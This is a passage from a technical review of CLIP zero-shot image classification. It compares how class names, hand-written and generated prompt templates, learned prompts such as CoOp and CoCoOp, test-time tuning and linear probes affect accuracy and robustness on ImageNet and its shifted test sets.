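Such mistakes are common. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization* counted 12,605 validation images (25.2%) for which the right class was among CLIP's five highest scores but not first. Some class names were too narrow or lacked a parent term. A "tusker" is an elephant, but its name doesn't include the word "elephant", while the competing class "Asian elephant" does. Other names were too broad. CLIP classified most "balloon" images as "airship", and using the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often fixed the error.

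A prompt also has to match what the label covers in the dataset, which may differ from what the word means. ImageNet has a class "canoe" but no class "kayak". In *Flaws of ImageNet*, a text classifier that used the word "kayak" for the canoe class got every canoe image right. Choosing that name requires looking at the images, because the class list alone doesn't suggest it.

### How far "zero-shot" still holds

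"Zero-shot" means that a classifier is made without labelled examples of the task, but CLIP's developers had labelled results to guide the wording of their prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe the selected templates as "extensively tuned on ImageNet", and Allingham and colleagues write that CLIP's hand-written prompts were "manually tuned over a year". So the 68.74% is not quite what to expect on a new task with no labelled images to check the wording against.

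One way this tuning could inflate the score is by selecting templates that happen to suit the particular validation images. There are about 3.2 billion ways to choose 7 templates from 80, so the choice can carry at most 32 bits of information about the images. Even if somebody had tried every combination on the 50,000 validation images and kept the best, the expected inflation would be below 1.5 points by a standard statistical bound. The real figure is probably much lower, since the candidates agree on most images and nobody tried them all. The seven selected templates beat the full 80 by only 0.4 points. A linear probe has 512,000 fitted numbers, so it can adapt to its data far more closely than a choice of templates can.

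The other way is to learn ImageNet's labelling conventions, as in the kayak example. These conventions apply to the shifted sets as well as the validation images, because the shifted sets reuse ImageNet's classes. Better names should therefore help on sketches and paintings too. This makes the curated text classifier a fair comparison for a trained head, which learns the same conventions from its training labels.

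The templates also seem to be tuned to CLIP. Allingham and colleagues tried them on LiT, a text-image model from Google. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, the hand-written ensemble scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than the bare class name. With LiT's ViT-L/16, it scored 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on the four shifted sets. LiT's higher starting accuracy, 78.26%, leaves less room for improvement, but the difference in gains is still large, so a prompt list that works well for one encoder may not be a strong baseline for another.

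### Whether wording changes robustness

All this shows that wording affects accuracy. Whether it affects *robustness* is a harder question, and Fang and colleagues tested it systematically. They took a trained CLIP model and varied four things:

- The templates came from OpenAI's list, or were left out, or consisted of one to ten random words with the class name somewhere among them.
- The class names came from OpenAI, from WordNet or from both.
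- The number of templates was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 80.
- The maximum number of synonyms per class was 1, 2 or 4.

This allows up to 135 distinct classifiers, since the number of templates makes no difference when none are used. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments, and accuracy varied widely. Some wordings had higher effective robustness than OpenAI's but substantially lower accuracy, and on most of the shifted sets the change matched the effect of mixing in random answers. Fang and colleagues conclude that prompts are not the source of CLIP's robustness.

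Figures from Allingham and colleagues allow a small check of this. Replacing 6.4% of the 80-template ensemble's answers with random ones would lower its ImageNet accuracy to 63.94%, the same as using the bare class name. The table compares the two classifiers on the shifted datasets.

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 63.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 74.9 |
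| 80 templates, 6.4% random answers | 63.9 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 72.4 |

On three of the four shifted sets, removing the templates has almost exactly the same effect on accuracy as replacing some of the classifier's answers with random guesses. On ImageNet-R, accuracy is 2.5 points higher than random replacement would give, which fits the suspicion that leaving out the word "photo" helps there.

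The ensemble may be another small exception. Its average gain of 2.2 points on the four shifted sets is about twice what Crabbé and colleagues' fit predicts from the rise in ImageNet accuracy, although their average also includes ObjectNet. The extra point or so would be hard to see on a plot of a hundred classifiers whose accuracies vary widely, and would explain little of CLIP's lead over ordinary networks.

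This is consistent with the 5-point rise in effective robustness that Radford and colleagues got by writing class names for each test set, because the two experiments measured different things. Fang and colleagues used each W on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so a new wording changed the reference accuracy and the shifted accuracy together. Radford and colleagues changed W only for the shifted sets. The reference accuracy and the baseline's prediction therefore stayed the same, and any gain in shifted accuracy counted in full as effective robustness.

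Most of the gain from using each dataset's own class names came from the few datasets whose categories don't match ImageNet's. For example, a text classifier can have a column for the video category "person" instead of using ImageNet's narrower classes. On ObjectNet, whose categories closely overlap with ImageNet's by design, accuracy rose by only 2.3 points.

The 5-point gain is real, and rewriting the class list for a new dataset is worth doing when possible. But the gain comes from the flexibility of text classifiers and doesn't show that any particular W is more robust. A linear probe has columns only for the classes in its training labels, so a comparison of heads on the same 1,000 classes has to exclude this advantage.

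### Prompts written by language models, and a control with random words

Writing templates by hand is laborious, and a template adds the same words to every class. A language model can instead describe each class separately. *What does a platypus look like?* presents CuPL, a method that sends requests such as "Describe what a {class} looks like" to GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, and uses the answers as prompts. One answer was "A milk can looks like a large metal can with a lid." CuPL then averages the embeddings of each class's sentences.

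Compared with the ensemble of hand-written prompts, CuPL raised a larger CLIP encoder's accuracy from 75.54% to 76.69% on ImageNet, from 69.86% to 70.85% on ImageNetV2, and from 59.60% to 60.05% on ImageNet-Sketch. The paper describes CuPL as maintaining CLIP's robustness, which is about right. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.1 points, because accuracy there rose by 1.0 point, while an ordinary network with the same ImageNet gain would have gained 1.3.

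Much of the benefit of the descriptions seems to come from averaging several sentences, rather than from their visual details. In the paper's tests, "a photo of a {class}" scored 73.46%. One GPT-3 sentence per class scored 74.24%, and ten per class, all from one question, scored 75.71%. WordNet definitions are accurate and informative, but using each class's definition as its only prompt scored 73.44%, about the same as "a photo of a {class}". The first sentence of each class's Wikipedia article scored 68.20%.

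Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Waffling around for Performance*. They started from DCLIP, an earlier method that appends short GPT-3 descriptions to the class name, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random words or strings of characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", and averages 30 such prompts per class. The results are for ViT-B/32.

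| Text after the class name | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one template) | 62.01 | 54.71 | 40.73 | 29.63 | 65.97 |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 63.12 | 55.82 | 41.09 | 29.19 | 65.12 |
| Random words and characters | 63.31 | 55.92 | 42.00 | 31.52 | 67.31 |

Random text did at least as well as the descriptions on every dataset. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the descriptions did worse than no description. WaffleCLIP also slightly beat an ensemble of 30 templates drawn at random from OpenAI's list, which scored 62.79% on ImageNet and 55.49% on ImageNetV2.

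Further tests by Roth and colleagues help explain this. If DCLIP scores a class by its best-matching description instead of the average, ImageNet accuracy falls to 61.67%, below that of the single template. Giving every class the same randomly drawn descriptions barely lowers accuracy (63.10%), whereas giving each class another class's list lowers it to 59.62%. So the text encoder does respond to the content of a description, but correct content barely raises accuracy.

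Adding random noise directly to the class vectors and averaging doesn't help either. Under the additive model, noise added to one sentence's vector averages out and leaves e_{t,c}, the part specific to that sentence, unchanged. Changing the words around the class name changes e_{t,c} itself, so averaging can reduce it.

Descriptions can still be useful. They change more individual predictions than random text does, and combining the two gave the best results on a group of eight datasets. For ImageNet and its shifted versions, though, a method that uses a language model should outperform random words before its gain is credited to the model's knowledge.

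### Weighting the templates automatically

One could also give larger weights to templates that suit the dataset better. Allingham and colleagues do this without labels, starting from a pool of 247 templates written for many different datasets. Their method, ZPE (zero-shot prompt ensembling), takes each template's highest class score on each test image and averages these scores over the images. A high average suggests that the template suits the dataset.

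Used alone, this score favours the wrong templates. Several of the ten highest-scoring templates on ImageNet contained the word "person", although the classes have little to do with people. Common words tend to score highly with any image, and people appear in many pictures of other things. ZPE therefore computes each prompt's average score on 20,000 random web images and its average on the test images, and subtracts half of each from the prompt's score. A softmax then turns the corrected template scores into weights.

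| Ensemble, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hand-written templates, equal weights | 68.31 | 61.83 | 47.65 | 49.13 | 77.31 |
| Pool of 247, equal weights | 67.59 | 61.37 | 46.92 | 49.35 | 77.33 |
| Pool of 247, ZPE weights | 68.56 | 62.23 | 47.92 | 49.61 | 77.69 |

ZPE beats the hand-written list on all five sets, by less than half a point each time. It is useful in practice because nobody has to tune a list by hand. The equal-weight pool loses only 0.7 points on ImageNet, even though it includes many templates meant for satellite photos, textures and human actions.

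ZPE computes new template weights for each test set from that set's images, which complicates robustness comparisons. On ImageNet-R, the highest-weighted templates mention drawings, sketches, embroidery and paintings, so the method has in effect detected the shift and adapted to it. That is legitimate when a user has a batch of unlabelled images from the new source (a tenth of the test set was enough, together with 5,000 of the random web images), but a static trained head does not adapt to those images. The 80-template ensemble is the fairer baseline because it uses the same W for every test set.

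Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested prompting methods on newer encoders in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, which evaluates 84 CLIP models. They found that prompts from language models raise accuracy, but no method is consistently best. The gains may not extend to calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or to detecting images that belong to none of the classes.

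Names and templates still matter on recent models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) again found OpenAI's class names better than WordNet's. With a further improved list of names, the single template "itap of {class}" scored almost a point higher on ImageNet than the name alone. An oracle that used the validation labels to pick the best template for each class raised accuracy to 89.96%. No zero-shot user could reach this upper limit, and chance inflates it, because each class has only 50 validation images and one image changes the class's accuracy by 2 points. Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. Only 32% of the images in the class "polecat" are labeled correctly, and the paper found that seemingly random templates do well on such classes.

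## Learning the prompt from labelled images

Rewording prompts by hand is slow and covers only a small set of sentences. CoOp uses gradient descent to learn the prompt as vectors, which need not correspond to any words. It learns them from labelled images, typically 16 per class, so the result is a trained head. For ImageNet, this takes 16,000 images, or 1.2% of the training set.

### How CoOp fits the context

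CoOp's prompt for class k puts M context vectors in front of c_k, the embedding of the class name:

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_k]$$

Fitting then goes as follows:

1. Set the context vectors v_1 to v_M to small random values, or to the embeddings of "a photo of a".
2. Run all K prompts through the frozen text encoder to get the K columns of W.
3. Run a batch of labelled images through the frozen image encoder and score them with W.
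4. Compute the cross-entropy loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the text encoder and update only the context vectors.

On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 passes over the labelled images. W is fixed after training, so classifying an image with CoOp takes no more computation than with written prompts.

The gradient shows how this differs from fitting W directly. For an image with features z and correct class y, it is

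$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,J_{k,m}^{\top} z$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, the bracketed 1 equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J_{k,m} is the matrix of derivatives of column k with respect to context vector m. If a picture of a dog gets probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, the loss falls if the dog column moves towards z and the cat column moves away. A linear probe can make both moves separately. CoOp adds up the corrections from all 1,000 columns and applies the total to the same few vectors, so a correction survives only if it suits many classes at once.

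Learning the prompt that goes into the text encoder seems to work better than adjusting the encoder's output. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches with a ResNet-50 encoder and 16 images per class. Adding a transformation layer to the text encoder's output raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.18% to 58.86%, and adding a bias term instead raised it to 60.93%. CoOp, which learns the prompt, raised it to 62.95%. Fine-tuning the image encoder on the same images reduced accuracy to 18.28%.

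The fitted vectors are hard to interpret. The nearest vocabulary entries to the 16 vectors learned on ImageNet include "filmed", "fruit" and "marvelcomics". Zhou and colleagues warn that the nearest word may be a poor guide to what a vector does. If the vectors start at "a photo of a", those words mostly remain the nearest after fitting.

### CoCoOp's image-dependent context

CoCoOp's small network has two layers and sets negative values to zero between them. Its output π(z) shifts every context vector by the same amount:

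$$v_m(z) = v_m + \pi(z)$$

Fitting adjusts both this network and the context vectors. Two pictures with identical features still get the same prediction, so CoCoOp couldn't separate the cats from the sketched dogs in the earlier two-dimensional example either.

CoCoOp keeps the image encoder frozen, so it allows a fair comparison of heads, but it takes much more computation than CoOp. When training on ImageNet, CoOp encodes its 1,000 prompts once per batch, while CoCoOp encodes 1,000 prompts for every image. To fit the computation into memory, Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp on one image at a time, for 10 passes. CoCoOp's training therefore encodes 160 million prompts, compared with 25 million for CoOp with 50 passes and batches of 32. Evaluating CoCoOp on the validation images requires encoding another 50 million prompts, while CoOp needs 1,000.

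In *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023) measured training times of 6 milliseconds per image for CoOp and 160 for CoCoOp. In *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2024) measured 1.8 and 47 milliseconds with a ResNet-50, which is nearly the same ratio.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted sets

The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled images per class. The first three rows come from the CoOp paper and the last from the CoCoOp paper.

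| Head | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written template | 66.73 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 | 57.2 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 71.92 | 64.18 | 46.71 | 48.41 | 74.32 | 58.4 |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 71.73 | 64.56 | 47.89 | 49.93 | 75.14 | 59.4 |
| CoCoOp, 4 vectors | 71.02 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 | 59.9 |

CoOp with 4 vectors gains 5.0 points on ImageNet over the single template, and 3.7, 1.7, 2.2 and 1.2 points on V2, Sketch, A and R. CoCoOp gains 4.3 points on ImageNet and 3.2, 2.6, 2.9 and 2.2 on the shifted sets. (The linear probe in the CoOp paper scores below the single template on all five.)

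CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp on Sketch, A and R does not come from having more parameters. Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors to match CoCoOp's size and trained both on half of ImageNet's classes. On the other half, CoOp's accuracy was 5 points lower than CoCoOp's. CoCoOp's shorter training may explain part of its advantage, though, because fewer passes leave less time to adapt to the training photographs.

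### Whether learned prompts are more robust

The CoOp paper says the method has "much stronger robustness than the zero-shot model". The table supports the direction of this claim if robustness means relative robustness and the zero-shot model uses one template, since accuracy rises on every shifted test set. But accuracy rises more on ImageNet than on any of them.

On ImageNetV2, the published baseline predicts a 5.3-point gain for an ordinary network that improves from 66.73% to 71.73% on ImageNet. CoOp gains 3.7 points, so its effective robustness falls from 7.0 points to 5.4, while CoCoOp's falls to 5.7. For the average over shifted sets, the fit by Crabbé and colleagues predicts gains of 3.7 points for CoOp and 3.2 for CoCoOp, but the actual gains are 2.2 and 2.7. This second comparison is rough because the fit also covers ObjectNet, which neither paper tested. Both comparisons suggest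 that learned prompts are a loss under the two-head rule, though a smaller one for CoCoOp.

The choice of text classifier matters even more. The next table uses the 80-template ensemble described earlier as the baseline on all five sets.

| Difference from 80 templates | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 4 vectors | +3.39 | +2.68 | −0.35 | +0.04 | −2.51 | −0.04 |
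| CoCoOp, 4 vectors | +2.68 | +2.19 | +0.51 | +0.74 | −1.47 | +0.49 |

CoOp's average gain disappears, and about half a point of CoCoOp's remains. Both methods keep a clear gain on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, whose pictures come from nearly the same source as the training photographs. Both lose on ImageNet-R, where many of the 80 templates describe the art and toys in the pictures. A single context fitted to photographs is unlikely to suit such images.

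A table in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) shows a similar result when ImageNet itself is left out of the averages. CoOp then averages 59.28% and the ensemble 59.35%. The table's own averages, which include ImageNet, are 61.72% for CoOp and 61.15% for the ensemble.

The heads can also be compared at equal ImageNet accuracy without a baseline trend. Replacing 4.7% of CoOp's answers with random ones would lower its ImageNet accuracy to the ensemble's 68.34%. Its accuracy would then be 61.5% on ImageNetV2, 45.6% on Sketch, 47.6% on A and 71.6% on R, which is between 0.4 and 6 points below the ensemble on each. The comparison favours CoOp on ImageNetV2, because replacing answers at random raises effective robustness there.

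CoOp is still the better classifier for photographs, but on a mixture of photographs, sketches and paintings it does about as well as a list of 80 prompts that needs no training.

DOSCO-2k, a set of seven benchmarks in which the object's surroundings change, provides better evidence for learned prompts. The different contexts are identified automatically by a network trained to recognise places. With ViT-B/16, the text classifier averages 67.2% in unseen contexts, CoOp 73.3% and CoCoOp 72.7%. The gain is large, but the benchmarks include aircraft models, car models and human actions, on which labelled examples help a great deal even without a shift. Accuracies for the familiar contexts aren't reported, so we can't tell how much of the gain is robustness.

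### Context length and the number of labelled images

A longer context gives the optimiser more numbers to fit, with 8,192 in sixteen vectors and 2,048 in four. The CoOp paper compares the two lengths on four encoders, and the table shows the change relative to one written template.

| Encoder | Vectors | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
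| ResNet-50 | 4 | +5.2 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 16 | +5.0 | +3.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 4 | +4.4 | +3.8 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | +4.8 | +3.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | +4.3 | +3.5 | +0.7 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | +5.0 | +3.7 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The shorter context is more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons on shifted sets, and raises average accuracy on those sets by 0.8 to 1.2 points, depending on the encoder. The longer context is slightly more accurate on ImageNet with three of the four encoders. With 16 vectors, CoOp is less accurate than even the single template on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shorter context overfits less because it has fewer parameters.

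Fewer labelled images make the problem worse. Zhang fitted 16 vectors on ResNet-50 with only 4 images per class. Compared with the single template, CoOp then gained 1.3 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on V2, but lost 2.3 on Sketch, 0.4 on A and 2.5 on R. Its average over the four shifted sets was 39.4%, against 40.6% for the template. So whether learned prompts do better than written ones under shift depends on the settings, even when the baseline is the weakest written prompt.

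No single context length is best for everything. Longer contexts gave CoOp higher average accuracy across 11 ordinary datasets, from food to satellite images, on test images similar to the training images. They also helped CoCoOp recognise classes absent from training.

### Why recognising new classes is a different test

Much of the later work on learned prompts tries to improve results on base-to-new generalisation, a test from the CoCoOp paper. Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into two equal groups, base and new. They fitted the context to 16 images per base class, then measured accuracy on each group separately, with only that group's class names as options.

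| ViT-B/16 | Base classes, 11 datasets | New classes, 11 datasets | Base classes, ImageNet | New classes, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written template | 69.34 | 74.22 | 72.43 | 68.14 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 76.47 | 67.88 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.98 | 70.43 |

CoOp scores 11 points lower than the written templates on new classes and does worse on all 11 datasets. CoCoOp recovers most of the loss. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a fixed context fits too closely to the classes used to learn it.

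This is a real weakness, but it has little to do with image shift. The base-to-new test uses images from the same dataset as the training images but changes the class names, so the fitted context has to produce useful columns for names that were not used in the loss. On ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, the images change while the names and columns stay the same. A linear probe can be evaluated only on this second kind of test, because it has no columns for new classes.

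CoOp loses only 0.3 points on new classes in ImageNet, but its largest losses are on specialised datasets, such as 21 points on human actions and 19 on textures. The 63.22% accuracy on new classes is also sensitive to how CoOp is trained. When Yao and colleagues ran it again, they got 67.99% on new classes and 82.63% on base classes, the latter nearly the same as before.

In *MSGCoOp*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of the difference. They fitted a set of prompts to ImageNet for 100 passes, and these had the highest average accuracy on the four shifted sets of any method they compared. On ten datasets with other classes, the same prompts averaged 64.17%, below the 65.12% for written prompts. Stopping after 5 passes raised that average to 65.92% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by about a point. Better accuracy on new classes is therefore poor evidence of better accuracy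 on new kinds of pictures.

### KgCoOp and its successors

Yao and colleagues noticed that CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes when its fitted columns lay further from the columns of the written template. Their method, KgCoOp, adds a penalty on that distance to the cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert w_k - w_k^{\text{text}}\rVert^2$$

Here w_k is the column from the learned prompt and w_k^text is the column from "a photo of a {class}". KgCoOp computes the w_k^text columns only once, so it trains as fast as CoOp. With λ = 8, it averages 73.6% accuracy on new classes, compared with 67.99% for the paper's CoOp baseline, but is 1.9 points less accurate on base classes.

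On ImageNet, the penalty reduces the average squared distance from 0.18 to 0.006, which for vectors of length 1 reduces the angle from about 24 degrees to about 4. KgCoOp still scores 71.2%, 0.3 points below CoOp. Most of the gain from a learned prompt therefore requires only a slight rotation of the text classifier's columns.

Other methods limit the movement differently. ProGrad discards the part of each update that conflicts with the predictions of the written prompt. MSGCoOp learns several contexts in parallel and averages their scores. Its training also pushes the contexts apart from one another and pulls their average towards descriptions written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

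*Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li et al., 2025) surveys these methods and sorts them by the part of CLIP they adapt. The table combines the survey's figures with those from the papers above. All results are for ViT-B/16, and the average excludes ImageNet.

| Method | Fitted to labelled images | Alters the image features | ImageNet | Average of V2, Sketch, A and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
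| One template | No | No | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| 80 templates | No | No | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| CuPL (GPT-3 descriptions) | No | No | 69.6 | 60.0 |
| ProGrad | Yes | No | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| CoOp, as re-run in the CoCoOp paper | Yes | No | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp | Yes | No | 71.0 | 59.9 |
| KgCoOp | Yes | No | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| AAPL | Yes | No | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| MSGCoOp | Yes | No | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| UPT | Yes | Yes | 72.6 | 60.0 |
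| MaPLe | Yes | Yes | 70.7 | 60.3 |
| PromptSRC | Yes | Yes | 71.3 | 60.7 |

The six heads trained on labelled images with unaltered image features score within 1.3 points of each other. Sampling error from the limited number of test images alone gives each average a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, but results also vary with random initialisation and the choice of labelled images, so the order of methods with similar scores is weak evidence of which is better. Using 80 templates instead of one adds 2.2 points, about twice the improvement from CoOp in 2021 to MSGCoOp in 2025.

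CuPL is the harder baseline to beat. Its GPT-3 descriptions are not fitted to images, yet its average is within 0.1 points of KgCoOp's. The two tie on Sketch and A, CuPL is slightly ahead on R, and KgCoOp leads by 0.8 points on V2 and 1.6 on ImageNet. These figures come from different papers, and differences in implementation can easily change results by half a point. Still, MSGCoOp's lead of 0.4 points over CuPL is small for a method that uses 16,000 labelled images as well as descriptions from a newer language model.

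Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 has hardly changed either. It ranges from 5.0 to 5.7 points for all six heads, compared with 6.4 for the 80 templates and 6.5 for CuPL. CoOp's successors have mainly added accuracy that CoOp failed to gain on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A.

### Methods that also change the image features

UPT, MaPLe and PromptSRC learn extra vectors for the image encoder as well as for the text. Papers often call the encoder frozen because its original weights stay fixed, but the extra vectors pass through its layers alongside the image patches and change the features it outputs. Any difference from a text classifier therefore combines the effects of a new W and a new z, so these methods don't belong in a comparison of heads.

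CoCoOp uses the image features only to build its text prompt and leaves the features themselves unchanged. Yao and colleagues list it with UPT as using both visual and textual prompts, which can mislead readers. Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of method, listing CoCoOp as a text method with visual information merged in and MaPLe as a method with parallel text and visual prompts.

### Tuning the prompt on a single test image

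Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, fits a prompt without any labels. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* introduced the method, which starts from a written prompt and adjusts its embeddings separately for each test picture:

1. Make many randomly altered views of the picture, for example by cropping it.
2. Classify every view and keep the most confident tenth.
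3. Average the class probabilities of those views.
4. Change the prompt to reduce the entropy of the average.
5. Classify the original picture with the changed prompt.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

The entropy of the average prediction across views is low only if the individual predictions are confident and agree. If the model is certain of "dog" in one view and "cat" in another, the average gives each a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69. If it is certain of "dog" in both, the entropy is 0. Selecting views with confident predictions keeps a crop that misses the object from influencing the result.

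Zanella and Ben Ayed compare TPT to written prompts and to their own method, MTA. MTA keeps the prompt fixed and looks for the point where the views' feature vectors cluster most densely, giving outlying views less weight. It then classifies that point instead of the original image's features.

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
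| 80 templates, majority vote | 68.38 | 62.10 | 47.96 | 49.95 | 77.38 | 59.3 |
| TPT | 68.94 | 63.41 | 47.97 | 54.63 | 77.04 | 60.8 |
| MTA, one template | 69.29 | 63.61 | 48.58 | 57.41 | 76.92 | 61.6 |
| MTA, 80 templates | 70.08 | 64.24 | 49.61 | 58.06 | 78.33 | 62.6 |
| MTA with CoOp | 73.99 | 66.97 | 49.96 | 59.29 | 78.20 | 63.6 |

TPT's average is 3.6 points above the single template's but only 1.4 above the ensemble's, and most of that 1.4 comes from a 4.7-point gain on ImageNet-A. Unlike CoOp, TPT doesn't reduce effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness there is 7.3 points, about the same as the single template's, as one would expect of a method that never fits to ImageNet labels.

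However, MTA gains more from the views without tuning a prompt. The extra views therefore seem to matter more than the learned prompt, perhaps because some crops frame the object better than the original picture does. This also makes it uneven to compare TPT with an ordinary text classifier, since TPT uses the features of many views and the text classifier uses those of one. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they give CoOp and the ensemble the same views. CoOp leads by 1.0 point on average, mostly because of a 2.7-point lead on V2, and the two are level on ImageNet-R. This is CoOp's best result against an ensemble, although its lead on ImageNet is still much larger, at 3.9 points.

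Tuning the prompt on each image is slow because every image requires its own forward and backward pass through the text encoder. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, avoid this with Self-TPT, which adapts the prompt once to each new list of class names. But Self-TPT first trains on a classification task with a source dataset, so unlike TPT, it needs labels.

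Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the confident views agree on the wrong class, tuning increases confidence in that class. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies such overconfident errors as a source of bias in the tuned prompt. Its method gives more weight to reliable predictions and penalises disagreement between the image and text sides during tuning.

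## Fitting a linear probe to ImageNet labels

A linear probe isn't constrained by the text encoder, so it can fit ImageNet's labels more closely than a learned prompt can. With the ViT-B/16 encoder and all of ImageNet's training labels, a probe scores 11.5 points higher on ImageNet than the 80-template text classifier. CoOp, which learns a prompt from 16 images per class, gains 3.4 points. But the probe is less accurate than the text classifier on four of the five shifted sets.

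### From stored features to a fitted W

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run each training image through the frozen encoder and store its feature vector z.
2. Set aside some of the training images for tuning.
3. Fit W and the biases b to the rest, once for each of several penalty strengths λ.
4. Keep the λ that gives the highest accuracy on the images set aside, and refit on all the training images.
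5. Measure accuracy on the validation images and the shifted sets.

Step 3 minimises the average cross-entropy over n images plus a penalty on the squared entries of W, known as L2 regularisation:

$$\min_{W,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid z_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

For ViT-B/16, the stored features of ImageNet's training set total 984 million numbers, or about 4 gigabytes. Once they are stored, the probe can be fitted without the images or the encoder. *CanViT* (2026) describes this procedure for five encoders from DINOv3, a family that Meta trained on images without captions. Storing only one vector per image means that the probe can't be trained on a new random crop in each pass. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses random crops and mirror images during fitting, which makes the training photographs more varied but doesn't add sketches.

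Radford and colleagues ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that processes all the images at each step, for up to 1,000 steps. They searched for λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, starting with seven widely spaced values and narrowing the search around the best one. For ImageNet, whose test labels are not public, they tuned λ on part of the training set and reported accuracy on the validation images.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fitted the probe in small batches instead, which was much faster and about as accurate. They tried four kinds of regularisation with 64 random settings each and kept the probe with the best accuracy on the reference data. For any λ above zero, the problem has a single best W, so the optimiser and the starting point affect the result only if fitting stops early.

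Tuning on ImageNet photographs can still put the probe at a disadvantage under shift, because two settings that perform equally well on ImageNet may differ elsewhere. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, two learning rates gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. The effect is probably smaller for a probe, which has far fewer weights to change. Tuning λ on sketches would avoid the problem, but the probe would then use labelled sketches, so the comparison would no longer be about fitting to ImageNet.

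A stronger penalty doesn't turn the probe into a text classifier either. As λ grows, W shrinks towards zero, and for classes of equal size its columns approach

$$w_k \approx \frac{\mu_k-\mu}{2\lambda K}$$

where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k's training images and μ is the average over all K classes. Even a heavily penalised probe therefore compares each test image with the average ImageNet photograph of each class. (A different penalty can pull W towards the text columns instead.)

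### Before or after the projection

CLIP's best model, ViT-L/14@336px, is a larger vision transformer that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. Its internal feature vectors have 1,024 numbers, and the final projection reduces them to 768. Radford and colleagues fitted their probe to the unprojected features. If the directions that the projection discards are useful for ImageNet but unreliable on other datasets, they could cause a loss of robustness unrelated to the labels.

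The replication by Wortsman and colleagues makes this unlikely. They wanted to average the probe's W with the text classifier's, so both had to apply to the same projected vector. Their probe scored 85.2% on ImageNet, against the original's 85.4%, and also lost accuracy on sketches, renditions, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. These losses were 0.3 to 1.9 points smaller than the original's, and the extra directions may account for part of that difference. The optimiser and the tuning changed too, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

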